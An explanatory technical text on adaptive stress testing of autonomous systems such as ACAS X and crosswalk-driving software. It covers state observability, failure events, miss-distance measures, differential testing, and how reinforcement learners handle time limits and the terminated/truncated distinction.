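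The effect of leftover randomness depends on what the agent observes. An agent that sees the new state after every step can cope with some of it, because a Markov decision process allows random transitions. Its scores will be too high, though, because they leave out the likelihood of events it didn't choose. An agent that relies on replay to know its state has a more basic problem, because the same actions may not lead to the same state again.

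### What the agent observes

The simplest case is an agent that sees the full state, [μ, z]. The Markov property then holds, because what the agent sees and the disturbance it chooses determine the next state. (An episode with a time limit adds the number of remaining steps to what the agent needs to know.)

In practice, agents often receive only part of the simulator state. In the crosswalk test of Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, the neural network received four numbers per pedestrian for the pedestrian's position and speed relative to the car. The car's software passes its measurements through a filter that also uses earlier ones, so its estimate of the pedestrian's position can differ between two situations with the same four numbers, and the car may brake in one and not in the other. Strictly speaking, the Markov property therefore fails. The network still found collisions that were more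 likely than those the tree search found, so an observation that captures most of the state may be good enough to find failures.

Some simulators, such as the ACAS X library, reveal none of their internal state. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) also lists limited observability among the difficulties of testing with CARLA. In a partially observable problem, an agent normally has to estimate the hidden state from clues. Here it can identify the state from the history of disturbances, because it chose them all itself. Similarly, a board game player who knew the starting square, every choice and every throw of the die would know exactly where the token was without seeing the board.

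Lee and colleagues therefore use the sequence of past seeds in place of the state. From a fixed start, each sequence leads to exactly one state, which the agent can reach again by resetting the simulator and replaying the seeds. The Markov property still holds, trivially, because the next history is the old one plus one seed. It holds even if the simulator's behaviour depends on events from long ago, because the history contains everything that could have caused those events. The method works only if the initial state is known, the agent controls all the randomness, and replay is exact. If replay drifts, one history corresponds to several states, and the agent's estimate of how promising that history is becomes an average over them.

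Histories also make it harder to reuse what the agent has learned. On the boat, disturbances of 2 and then 0 lead to position 1, as do disturbances of 0 and then 1. The two situations have the same future. An agent that observes the position treats them as the same, but one that observes only histories has to explore what follows each one separately. With continuous disturbances, it will almost never meet the same history twice unless it replays one.

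In the extreme case, the agent observes nothing and fixes the whole list of disturbances before the episode starts. If each disturbance is treated as a separate action, the agent can't rely on the Markov property, because the effect of a disturbance depends on a state that the agent neither sees nor reconstructs. The tester can avoid this by treating the whole list as one large action. In a deterministic simulator with a fixed start, some list still produces the best path, because the disturbances alone determine the path. But the agent loses the advantages of building a path step by step. If some randomness remains outside the agent's control, a fixed list is also worse in principle, because it can't respond to what happens during the episode.

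### A network that remembers its own disturbances

Koren and Kochenderfer wanted the agent to generalise while keeping the simulator closed, so they used a recurrent network, which carries a set of internal numbers from one step to the next. A feed-forward network takes a fixed set of inputs, which suits a state but not a history that grows with every step. At each step, the recurrent network received only its previous disturbance, updated its 64 internal numbers, and produced the averages of the distribution from which the next disturbance was drawn. It had no access to the positions of the car or the pedestrian.

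Such a network compresses the history into 64 numbers. The full history has the Markov property, but the compressed version has it only to the extent that the network has learned to keep the right information.

A second version also received the initial state, which matters because the same disturbances lead to different states from different starts. One network could then learn about a range of starts, with the car about 26 to 44 metres away and moving at 8.3 to 14 metres per second, and with the pedestrian's position and speed also varying. Koren and Kochenderfer split the range of each of the initial state's five numbers in half, which gave 32 regions. They ran the older methods and the first recurrent version separately from the centre of each region, but trained the second version once, on random starts from the whole range.

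| Agent | What it received | Regions with a collision | Best score | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search | its past actions | 21 of 32 | −145.80 | −192.92 |
| Feed-forward network | the simulator's state | 29 of 32 | −139.38 | −229.80 |
| Recurrent network, trained for one start | its last disturbance | 30 of 32 | −125.51 | −236.25 |
| Recurrent network, trained for all starts, tested at the centres | its last disturbance and the initial state | 25 of 32 | −98.85 | −148.48 |
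| The same network, tested at many starts per region | its last disturbance and the initial state | 32 of 32 | −91.67 | −133.86 |

(Scores closer to 0 again mean likelier collisions, but the formula differs from that of the earlier crosswalk test, so the two tables can't be compared.)

The second and third rows show the effect of hiding the state most directly. The recurrent network, which did not observe the state, found collisions in one more region than the feed-forward network, which did. Its best collision was more likely, but its average was slightly worse. At least on this problem, hiding the simulator's state reduced the agent's performance very little.

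The last two rows show the effect of giving the network the initial state. The general network found much more likely collisions than the specialised ones, but found none from seven of the 32 centres. The perfect result in the last row comes from an easier test, because the network could try many starting points in each region and keep the best result, while the other methods could start only from the centre. Still, the general network needed one training run instead of the 32 needed for the specialised networks. That number would have risen to 243 if each range had been divided into three parts instead of two.

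All of these results come from a deterministic simulator with one car, one pedestrian and episodes of at most 50 steps. A network that infers the state from its own actions cannot detect when the simulator diverges from the inferred state, so the results may not hold in a game engine where positions vary by half a metre.

### Disturbances that take effect late

A common mistake in choosing observations is to leave out earlier events whose effects are still pending. In the robot simulator that Zlotnikov and colleagues used, a disturbance moves the robot after step k, but the movement first appears in the camera image for step k + 2. At step k + 1, the model that steers the robot therefore still acts on an image from before the disturbance.

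During that time, the positions of the robot and the person don't determine what happens next. Two episodes can have the same positions, but if the image on its way to the model shows a recent push in one and an undisturbed robot in the other, the model will steer differently. To keep the Markov property, the state has to include the images that the simulator has rendered but not yet delivered, just as the ACAS X simulator has to track advisories to which the pilots haven't yet responded.

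The boat shows how much a delay can change. Suppose that the autopilot receives each position one step late:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − 0.5yₜ₋₁ + xₜ

The current position no longer determines what disturbance would take the boat to the limit, so the state has to be the pair of positions (yₜ, yₜ₋₁). A boat at 2 that was at 0 one step earlier gets no correction on the next move, so a disturbance of 1 takes it to the limit. If it was also at 2 one step earlier, it gets a correction of 1 and needs a disturbance of 2 to reach the limit.

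An agent that sees only the current position would mix up these two cases and learn something in between, so it might miss how fragile the delayed boat is. A disturbance of 1.5 at every step never makes the original autopilot fail, but with the delay it takes the boat to 1.5 and then 3 in two steps.

An agent that uses its own history doesn't have this problem, because the disturbances it has already chosen determine all the effects that are still pending. This is a strong reason to prefer histories for a simulator with undocumented delays, even if the simulator exposes some of its state.

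## Failure events that end an episode

Testers decide which simulator states count as failures before a search begins. Lee and colleagues call the set of these states E. For the boat, E contains every position with |y| ≥ 3. The failure event is the first entry into E, and it ends the episode.

### Why the end state is absorbing

In a Markov decision process, an episode ends when the simulator reaches an absorbing state, which it cannot leave whatever the agent does. The agent receives a reward for reaching that state and none afterward.

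In the boat example, disturbances of 1, 2 and 2 take the boat to 3.25. If it kept sailing, one calm step would bring it back to about 1.6, and a tester who looked only at the end of the episode would find nothing wrong. If 3.25 is absorbing, the boat stays there and the tester would see the failure. In random simulations where boats keep sailing after leaving the limits, about a third are outside at some point by step 50, but only about 0.9 per cent are outside at step 50 itself.

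Because failure states are absorbing, the last state alone shows whether an episode failed. Lee and colleagues can therefore define the goal of the search as finding the most likely path that ends in E. The path's likelihood includes only the disturbances up to the failure.

### Failures between time steps

For ACAS X, the failure event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

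The simulator updates the aircraft once per simulated second. If it also checks for failures only once per second, fast aircraft can pass through the zone between two checks. For example, two airliners flying directly towards each other at 450 knots each close at about 1,519 feet per second. If they are at the same altitude and 700 feet apart at one check, they will have passed each other and be about 819 feet apart at the next. Both distances are above 500 feet, so the simulator reports no failure, even though the aircraft collided between the checks.

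At that speed, a head-on pass has about a 34 per cent chance of falling between checks. A pass through the centre of the zone can be missed at any closing speed above 1,000 feet per second, and an off-centre pass can be missed at lower speeds. Aircraft that pass 400 feet to the side of each other stay within 500 feet for only 600 feet of relative travel, so they can be missed at any speed above 600 feet per second. Vertical speed further shortens the time in the zone. In one encounter that Lee and colleagues found, both aircraft moved vertically towards each other at more than 70 feet per second, which would take them through the zone's 200-foot height in less than a second and a half.

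This problem is simple to solve in a simulator like this one, where each aircraft moves in a straight line during the second. A program can calculate when the horizontal distance is below 500 feet and when the vertical distance is below 100 feet, then test whether the two periods overlap. For the airliners, the horizontal distance is below 500 feet from 0.13 to 0.79 seconds after the first check. If the motion is more complicated, the simulator can run several short physics steps for each disturbance the agent chooses.

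Missed crossings harm a search for failures less than they harm an estimate of the failure probability. An agent that controls the pilots' accelerations can change when the aircraft pass each other so that a check occurs while they are inside the zone. Changing an aircraft's speed by 10 feet per second 40 seconds in advance moves it by 400 feet, which may make the trajectory only slightly less likely. Random simulation doesn't adjust the timing in this way, so it would undercount fast head-on encounters.

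### Failures that depend on the whole path

Many requirements concern more than a single moment. In their survey, Corso and colleagues define safety properties over sequences of states and write them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One of their examples requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds, so no single position violates it.

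The 100-second time limit is essential for testing whether the vehicle reaches its goal. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, under which a bad event never happens, from liveness properties, under which a good event eventually happens. A single episode can prove that a safety property is false, but not that a vehicle will never reach its goal, because the vehicle might arrive after the simulation stops. With the time limit, a vehicle that hasn't arrived after 100 seconds has failed.

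To detect failures like this, the simulator needs a monitor, a small program that records what matters for the requirement during the episode. For the goal, it records the elapsed time and whether the vehicle has arrived. For a rule that a car must not follow another too closely for ten seconds, it keeps a counter that goes up by one every second while the car is too close and resets to zero when it isn't. The failure set is then every state in which the counter equals 10.

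The state must include the monitor's memory. Otherwise the Markov property fails, because two situations with the same positions and speeds can have different futures. A car that has followed too closely for nine seconds is one second from failure, while a car that has just started following too closely has ten seconds left. The full state becomes [μ, z, c], where c is the counter.

The same happens on the boat if failure means being 2 or more away from the course for three steps in a row. At y = 2.2, a disturbance of 0.9 takes the boat to 2. This causes a failure only if the boat was also 2 or more away on the step before it was at 2.2. As with delayed effects, an agent that sees only the position can't tell these cases apart, but one that uses its history of disturbances can.

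### Miss distance

Failures are rare, so most early episodes in a search end without one. The agent uses the miss distance to identify which of these episodes came closest to failure. Lee and colleagues let the user define the miss distance, provided it is never negative, and expect a good definition to speed up the search considerably.

For ACAS X, they use the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point in the encounter. This also depends on the whole path. Two encounters can end with the aircraft in the same positions, five miles apart, after a closest approach of 600 feet in one and 6,000 feet in the other. The monitor therefore has to store the smallest distance so far, and this number joins the state:

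mₜ₊₁ = min(mₜ, distance at step t + 1)

Measuring the distance only at the end of the episode, as in the crosswalk tests, needs no such memory but can rank episodes badly. A car that misses a pedestrian by half a metre at 11.2 metres per second and drives on for two seconds ends more than 22 metres away. The agent gets a better score for a harmless episode in which the car stops safely 3 metres short of the pedestrian, because the final distance is smaller.

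The closest approach is also flawed as a measure, because straight-line distance doesn't match the flat shape of the collision zone. Some safe separations are therefore shorter than some failing ones, although Lee and colleagues describe the measure as reaching its minimum at a near mid-air collision. The last column of this table shows an alternative, the larger of the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100.

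| Horizontal (ft) | Vertical (ft) | Straight-line distance (ft) | Failure? | Margin (ft) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 480 | 90 | 488 | yes | −10 |
| 0 | 120 | 120 | no | 20 |
| 510 | 0 | 510 | no | 10 |

The smallest margin over the whole encounter is called the robustness of the requirement, and falsification tools minimise it. Temporal logic provides a way to calculate it for much more complicated requirements. But Corso and colleagues warn that robustness can change abruptly and that variables with large values can dominate it. For example, two aircraft at the same altitude and two miles apart have a margin of about 10,000 feet, and their altitudes have no effect on it.

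### A failure that only the finished episode reveals

The trajectory predictor that Moss and colleagues tested runs only after the agent has chosen all 12 waypoints, so it can't fail halfway through an episode. Every episode therefore has the same length, and whether the predictor fails depends on the finished flight plan.

The failure they looked for is an inconsistency in the predictor's output. The flight path consists of straight lines and circular arcs. For each arc, they compared the length that the predictor gave with the length they calculated from the arc's angle and radius. If the two differed by more than 10 feet anywhere on the path, the episode counted as a failure. With Δ as the largest difference in feet, the miss distance is

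d = 100 · log(10/Δ)

If the logarithm is natural, as in the programming language they used, the miss distance is 230 for a difference of 1 foot, 0 for 10 feet and −230 for 100 feet. Unlike the miss distance of Lee and colleagues, it becomes negative after a failure and keeps falling as the failure gets worse, so it also measures severity.

The reward also had to change. Every step earns zero until the end, when the agent receives log p − d, where p is the likelihood of the whole flight plan. If the plan is a failure, this value is multiplied by 100, which can make a mild failure score worse than a plan that doesn't fail. For example, if log p = −300, a plan with d = 100 isn't a failure and scores −400, while a plan with d = −100 is a failure and scores −20,000. Only failures severe enough to make log p − d positive benefit from the factor of 100, so this reward favours extreme failures.

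Moss and colleagues ran four methods for 5,000 episodes each on flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The cross-entropy method in the table repeatedly shifts its sampling distribution towards the episodes that came closest to failure.

| Method | Failures | First failure (episode) | Lowest miss distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | none | 411 |
| Random simulation | 5 | 128 | −1,128 |
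| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 | −1,077 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 | −1,148 |

The navigation database contains real routing procedures, and the largest error on any sampled route was about 2 inches. The worst failure that adaptive stress testing found corresponds to an error of about 160 nautical miles, more than three times the average distance between waypoints in the simulator.

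The 4,394 failures represent fewer than 4,394 separate defects, because some differ only slightly from one another. Up to about episode 500, the tree search behaved much like random simulation. After that it mostly repeated and refined failures it had already found. Many of the failures come from two identical waypoints in a row. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, adds that duplicate waypoints don't always cause a failure, because the neighbouring waypoints matter too. Only adaptive stress testing found certain failures with waypoints that were close together but not identical. In one of these failures, two waypoints about 486 feet apart produced an arc that ran about 3 nautical miles past its intended end.

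Moss and colleagues also report that the failures found by adaptive stress testing were about 13 times as likely as those found by random simulation. Their printed formula for this comparison divides one log-likelihood by another, which can't give the values in their results. Those values look like ordinary likelihood ratios, and if they are, the figure of 13 makes sense.

The engineers received the failures as input files that they could replay. To find out whether an error in a predicted arc would endanger a flight, testers would have to run each case through the full flight management system, with its guidance and a simulated aircraft.

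### What happens after the first failure

When an episode stops at the first failure, the search loses information about severity. Lee and colleagues state that they don't distinguish between degrees of failure. Once the agent has found a failure, it only searches for a more likely path. A collision at 2 metres per second therefore counts the same as one at 15, although the faster car has 56 times the kinetic energy. Similarly, a simulation that stops at a near mid-air collision doesn't show whether the aircraft would actually have hit each other.

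Ending the episode at the first failure can also hide later failures, whether or not they are related to the first. In an encounter between three aircraft, a manoeuvre that fails to avoid one aircraft might also send the pilot towards the other, but the episode ends before that second conflict can develop. If driving software has one fault that shows up after three seconds and an unrelated one that shows up after thirty, the agent gains little by avoiding the early fault to reach the later one, because every extra step makes the path less likely.

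Testers can recover some of this without changing the search method. They can define a stricter failure set, such as collisions above 5 metres per second, and search again. They can remove a known fault from the failure set until engineers have fixed it. They can also let the simulation continue after the first failure, with a monitor that records what has already gone wrong, but this is useful only if the simulated physics remain realistic after a crash.

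### Endings without a failure

An episode that reaches the time limit without a failure ends in a timeout. Testers can also end an episode early when a failure is no longer likely, for example because a delivery robot has reached its goal or a car has passed the crosswalk. These end states are also absorbing, but they lie outside E.

In *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the agent drives a car and tries to lure the tested car into a crash. The episode ends if the tested car crashes. It also ends, with a penalty for the agent, if the agent's car crashes or if the tested car is no longer one of the six cars around the agent's car. After that, the agent has little influence over the tested car, so continuing would waste computation.

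Such a rule is safe only if failure has become impossible or very unlikely. Aircraft that have passed each other and are flying apart can still end up in a near mid-air collision. Lee and colleagues found an encounter in which TCAS, the older collision avoidance system, cleared its advisories after the aircraft had crossed. The aircraft then turned back towards each other, and the near mid-air collision happened at 50 seconds. A simulator that stopped as soon as the aircraft began to separate would have missed it.

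### Failures that teach engineers nothing

If every collision counts as a failure, the search can return collisions that the system under test couldn't have prevented. This happened in the crosswalk test of Koren, Alsaif and colleagues. In two of its three versions, the pedestrian was to blame, and the collision didn't show how to improve the car. In the other, the car was at fault because it ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. That result suggested making the car watch for people beyond the kerb.

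A likelihood score alone doesn't remove these cases. In this disturbance model, a pedestrian keeps walking in the same direction on average, whatever the car does, so walking into a stationary car in their path lowers the likelihood very little. Real pedestrians usually stop or go round it. A more realistic model would make such collisions less likely, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues name a better pedestrian model as future work. They also propose counting only collisions for which the car is responsible.

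Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, put this proposal into practice with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. The rules define a minimum safe distance. With the parameters chosen for this test, a car at 11.2 metres per second needs about 9.1 metres to stop before a pedestrian who isn't moving along the road. When the distances along and across the road are both unsafe, the rules prescribe a response, such as braking hard. A collision counts as a failure only if the car broke the rules in more than a chosen fraction of the time steps. This failure set depends on the whole path, so a monitor has to count the steps on which the car broke the rules.

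One agent trained with the ordinary failure set and another with the fault-based one, and each then generated 1,000 sequences of disturbances. With the ordinary set, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the fault-based set, the car had broken the rules in every collision, usually in more than a quarter of the time steps. In one of these collisions, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

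The results depend on what the rules treat as the car's fault. In the subset of rules used here, if someone moves dangerously close from the side when the car is already too near to stop, the car only has to avoid moving sideways towards them. It can keep its speed and still count as blameless. A fault-based failure set can therefore exclude collisions that a more cautious car would have avoided or made less severe.

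Corso, Du and colleagues tried a different remedy in a test with two cars and two pedestrians, where a failure meant coming within half a metre. The ordinary search returned 25 failures, all of the same kind: the first car stopped well before the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then walked up to it. They added a reward for failures whose paths differed from those already found. To compare two paths, they divided each into the same number of segments and averaged the distances between the centres of matching segments. With the same number of search iterations, the results changed as follows:

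| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward for different paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to possible flaws in the driving software. The other 15 were still the pedestrian's fault, because the reward favours variety and does not account for blame. Corso, Du and colleagues planned to combine the two remedies.

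### Comparing two systems

Another way to exclude unavoidable failures is to test two systems at once and look for cases in which only one fails. A pedestrian walking into a stationary car, for example, would count as a failure for both systems. Lee and colleagues compare ACAS X with TCAS in this way and call the method differential stress testing.

The two simulators are identical apart from the collision avoidance system. At every step, the agent sends the same seed to both, so the pilots in both receive the same random commands as long as the two systems behave alike. The agent earns reward for a failure in the ACAS X simulator and loses reward for one in the TCAS simulator. If neither fails, the reward is higher when the ACAS X aircraft come closer together and the TCAS aircraft stay further apart. The reward also depends on the log-likelihoods of both paths.

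Absorbing states are important here because the two simulators often finish at different times. Suppose the system under test is the boat autopilot that corrects only a fifth of the distance, and the baseline is the original, which corrects half. A disturbance of 1.5 at every step takes the weaker autopilot's boat to 1.5, then 2.7, then 3.66, where it fails, while the other boat is only at about 2.6. The failed boat stays where it is and receives no more reward, and the other keeps sailing until it fails or reaches the time limit. The combined run ends when both boats' runs have ended. If it stopped at the first failure, the search could report a difference between the autopilots even though the baseline would have failed a few steps later.

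Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each, which made 27,000 paths per direction.

| System under test | Baseline | Paths with a near mid-air collision only for the system under test | Starting encounters they came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The search thus found 39 per cent more failures specific to TCAS. Lee and colleagues note that studies based on random simulation also favoured ACAS X, which reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17 to 54 per cent in the large sets of encounters they cite. The path counts overstate the evidence, because up to ten similar paths can come from one encounter. The 32 starting encounters are a better basis for comparison. If each were equally likely to count against either system, a split at least as uneven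 as 10 to 22 would occur about 5 per cent of the time.

The individual encounters are more useful to designers than the totals. In one, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and ACAS X warned the pilots too late to prevent a near mid-air collision. TCAS prevented it by warning them earlier. The ACAS X warning came late because the system waits longer before alerting, to reduce unnecessary alerts. In another encounter, TCAS issued an advisory to change direction just as the aircraft crossed in altitude. The pilots responded late and so manoeuvred back towards each other, and the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before the near mid-air collision. ACAS X issued its advisories slightly earlier and did not change them.

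The shared seed doesn't guarantee a fair comparison once the two systems give different advice, because the aircraft are then in different states and the same seed can produce different pilot commands in each simulator. One system may avoid a near mid-air collision partly because its pilots happened to fly more helpfully. Testers could check this by rerunning each encounter many times from the point where the simulators diverge, with new random commands. If the baseline still avoids the near mid-air collision in most of those runs, the difference is more likely to come from the system itself.

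## The maximum number of time steps

Some episodes never reach a failure, so the simulator needs a second rule for ending them. Lee and colleagues end an episode at the first entry into the failure set E or at the time limit t_max, whichever comes first. If T_E is the step on which the simulator first enters E, the episode ends at

t_end = min(T_E, t_max)

where T_E is infinite for a path that never fails.

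Disturbances of 1, 2 and 2 take the boat to 3.25 on the third step. With t_max = 50, this episode ends in a failure after three steps. With t_max = 2, it ends in a timeout while the boat is at 2.5. If the boat fails on the last step allowed, both conditions hold, and the episode counts as a failure under the reward of Lee and colleagues. A program that checks the limit first and stops there would record a timeout instead.

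The limit, t_max, is a number of steps, so the simulated time it covers depends on the length of each step. Fifty steps cover 50 seconds in a simulator that updates once per second, but only five seconds in one that updates ten times per second. A tester who shortens the steps to make the physics more accurate has to raise t_max as well, or the test will cover less time than before.

### Reasons for a limit

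The most obvious reason for a limit is to bound the amount of computation. Every episode starts from the initial state, so a search needs at most the number of episodes times t_max simulator steps. Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps for each two-aircraft encounter, or up to 100,000 steps per encounter and 10 million for all 100 encounters. Their comparison of ACAS X with TCAS used 3,000 episodes, two simulators and 2,700 encounters, or up to 810 million steps in each direction. When a search finds no failure, every episode runs to the limit, so a limit of 500 would make such a search take ten times as many steps.

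A limit also keeps the return finite. The agent receives the logarithm of the likelihood as its reward on every ordinary step, and on the boat even a perfectly calm step gives −0.92. Fifty calm steps add up to −46, and 5,000 to about −4,600. Without a limit, the return of a path that never fails would keep decreasing forever, and the agent couldn't compare two such paths. A discount factor below 1 would usually keep the return finite too, but late disturbances would count for less than early ones, so the return would no longer measure the likelihood of the path.

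The third reason for a limit is that, without one, asking whether a system will fail may give a useless answer. Normally distributed disturbances have no maximum size, so a boat that sails forever is certain to fail at some point, however good its autopilot is. It is more useful to ask whether the boat fails within 50 steps. It does in about a third of random episodes, and engineers can compare that fraction between two autopilots.

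### When the limit is part of the question

In the ACAS X tests, the limit is part of the question, because the testers want to know whether two aircraft can come too close within 50 seconds. Other limits only help with training. For example, a programmer who wants a robot to walk indefinitely might still stop each attempt after 300 steps so that the learning program practices in many different situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) shows that a program learns worse if it treats both kinds of limit the same way.

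If the time limit is part of the problem, the state should include the number of remaining steps, as it included the number of remaining throws in the board game. Pardo and colleagues describe a decision process with a limit of T steps as a stack of T copies of the same process. Each action moves the learner into the next copy, and the last copy leads only to a terminal state. A learner without access to the time can't determine which copy it is in.

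Their Last Moment problem is a small example. The learner starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B is a trap, where the only possible action costs 1 per step. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, so the learner should jump on the last one. With three steps, the returns are as follows:

| Steps left in A | Return from staying, then playing as well as possible | Return from jumping now |
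| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

A learner that observes the time can stay twice, then jump, and earn 1. One that observes only "A" has to use the same rule on every step. If it always jumps, it earns −1. If it jumps with probability one half on each step, it earns −0.375 on average. Its best policy is never to jump, which earns 0, and more training can't improve on this because its observations never include the time.

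The best disturbance for the boat also depends on the time left. Suppose that the boat is on course, at y = 0, and the agent wants the most likely path to y = 3. Each disturbance x contributes e^(−x²/2) to the likelihood, so the agent should make the sum of the squared disturbances as small as possible. (This ignores the constant 1/√(2π), which multiplies the density by about 0.40 on every step, whatever the disturbance, and therefore favours shorter paths.)

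With one step left, the only way to reach 3 is a push of 3. With two steps left, the autopilot cancels half of the first push before the second arrives, so the pushes must satisfy 0.5x₁ + x₂ = 3. With three steps left, they must satisfy 0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃ = 3. The sum of squares is smallest when each push is proportional to the number in front of it:

| Steps left | Cheapest pushes | Sum of squares |
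| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 1.2, then 2.4 | 7.20 |
| 3 | 0.57, then 1.14, then 2.29 | 6.86 |

The boat is in the same position in all three rows, but the best first push ranges from 3.0 to 0.57. With ten steps left, it is about 0.004, so the agent practically waits. If the agent always started with 0.57, it would run out of time before causing a failure when only one step remained. Always starting with 3.0 would cause a failure every time, but with three steps left, the path would be about 2.9 times less likely than the best one.

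Pardo and colleagues also tested the effect of a clock on 19 simulated control tasks, many of them involving robot movement. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a neural network, and gave one version the remaining time as an extra input. That version performed better and more reliably on several tasks. The advantage was clearest with a discount factor of 1, where the version without the clock often failed to settle on a good policy. Adaptive stress testing also sets the discount factor to 1, so this result is relevant to testers who train neural networks, although none of the 19 tasks was a stress test.

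Some stress-testing agents already have information about the time. The tree search of Lee and colleagues uses the list of past seeds as its state, so the length of the list gives the number of steps so far and, if the limit is fixed, the number remaining. The neural network in the crosswalk test did not receive the time as an input, but it did receive the positions of the car and the pedestrian relative to each other, which change as the episode goes on. Pardo and colleagues name such clues as one reason why agents that aren't given the time often do reasonably well. Other reasons are limits so long that timeouts almost never happen, and states that rarely recur at different times.

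Pardo and colleagues note that in a deterministic simulator with a fixed start, an optimal policy can depend on the time alone. In a stress test, such a policy is a list of disturbances fixed in advance.

### When the limit only helps training

Many reinforcement learning methods improve their estimates after every step instead of waiting for the end of the episode. Let v(s) be the learner's estimate of the return it will collect from state s onwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the method moves v(s) towards a target:

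target = r + γ · v(s′)

This is bootstrapping, in which the learner uses one estimate to improve another. Nothing follows a terminal state, so the target there is just r.

When a timeout exists only for convenience, however, the program should not treat it as a true ending. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright and could walk forever. With γ = 0.99, endless walking is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the programmer stops an attempt while the robot is walking well, the target for the last step should be 1 + 0.99 · 100 = 100. A program that treats the timeout as a true ending uses a target of 1, as if the robot had fallen over.

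The learner then gets contradictory targets for states that look the same, and its estimate settles between them. If all of the robot's states looked alike and the learner used every step equally often, episodes of 200 steps would reduce the estimate from 100 to about 67, and episodes of 1,000 steps would reduce it to about 91. Pardo and colleagues avoid this by adding the estimated value of the last state at every timeout of this kind, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping.

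The clearest example is Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. With this correction, a program trained only on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The corrected version also clearly outperformed ordinary PPO when both were trained on episodes of 300 steps and evaluated on episodes of up to a million.

Pardo and colleagues also trained Hopper to maximise its reward over only 300 steps, with the remaining time as an input. The robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain a little distance. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but both this behaviour and the earlier one suit the objectives they were trained for.

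*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) confirmed the benefit of bootstrapping at timeouts with another learning method and another physics simulator. Each experiment was repeated ten times with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. The improvement was largest for the Ant and HalfCheetah robots, which reach the time limit more readily than the others. This fits the explanation, because a robot that usually falls before the limit produces few timeouts for bootstrapping to correct.

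The same mistake can also harm learning in the many methods that store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. As the learner's behaviour changes, it runs out of time in different states, and the stored timeouts become misleading. Pardo and colleagues reproduced an earlier experiment with a 200-step limit in which a larger store of past steps made learning much worse. When they bootstrapped at the timeouts, the size of the store hardly affected learning.

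### Why the two treatments don't mix

If only failures within the limit count, bootstrapping at a timeout gives the agent credit for failures that come too late. Suppose the reward is 100 for a failure and minus the remaining distance to a failure for a timeout. If a boat episode reaches the limit at y = 2.5, which is 0.5 from a failure, the correct target is −0.5. But one more push of 1.75 would cause a failure, so the estimated value of that position may be about 98, and a program that bootstraps would use that value as the target even though the episode didn't fail. An agent trained this way has little reason to cause the failure before the limit.

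Leaving out the clock can cause a similar error even if the learner doesn't bootstrap at timeouts. Pardo and colleagues demonstrate this on a grid with two goals, which give rewards of 50 and 20. Every move has a penalty of 1, and the episode ends after three steps. A learner without a clock walks towards the nearest goal even when it can't get there in time. Before the timeout, it still adds the estimated value of the next cell, and this spreads the value of the goal to cells that are too far away. By their formula, a cell four moves from the larger goal would have a value of about 12, although the learner can't reach the goal from there in three steps. A learner with a clock stays in such a cell and avoids the penalty for moving.

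Testers may want a time limit only to help training, for example when learning to disturb a ship's autopilot that runs for weeks. Bootstrapping is then the right choice in principle, but it depends on good value estimates for states at the end of each episode and beyond. Pardo and colleagues warn that short episodes from a fixed start may never reach much of the state space, and recommend varying the initial state. Learning about weeks of operation from episodes of a few minutes would therefore mean giving up the fixed initial state that Lee and colleagues use.

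### Terminated and truncated

*Gymnasium* (2024) describes a Python library that provides a standard interface between learning programs and simulated environments. Its predecessor, Gym, used to return a single value called `done` when an episode ended. Programmers had to check a separate field to find out whether a timeout was the cause, and many didn't know about it. In July 2022, the developers checked the top four Google results for a tutorial on one popular learning method and found that only one handled timeouts correctly, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*.

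Since version 0.26, the `step` function has returned two values instead of `done`. `terminated` is true if the episode reached an ending that belongs to the Markov decision process, and `truncated` is true if something outside the process stopped it. The developers considered keeping `done` and storing the extra information inside it, but rejected the idea because old programs would have kept running without an error message, and the mistake would have gone unnoticed.

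The learning program should bootstrap unless `terminated` is true:

target = r + γ · (1 − terminated) · v(s′)

Here `terminated` counts as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false.

When a stress test checks whether the system fails within t_max steps, both a failure and a timeout should set `terminated`, rather than `truncated`, to true. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* treats reaching a time limit that is inherent in the task as a termination, and adds that the agent must in that case observe the remaining time.

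| How the episode ends | terminated | truncated | Add the value of the last state? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure event | true | false | no |
| Time limit that is part of the question | true | false | no |
| Time limit used only for training | false | true | yes |
| The computer runs out of its time allowance | false | true | yes |

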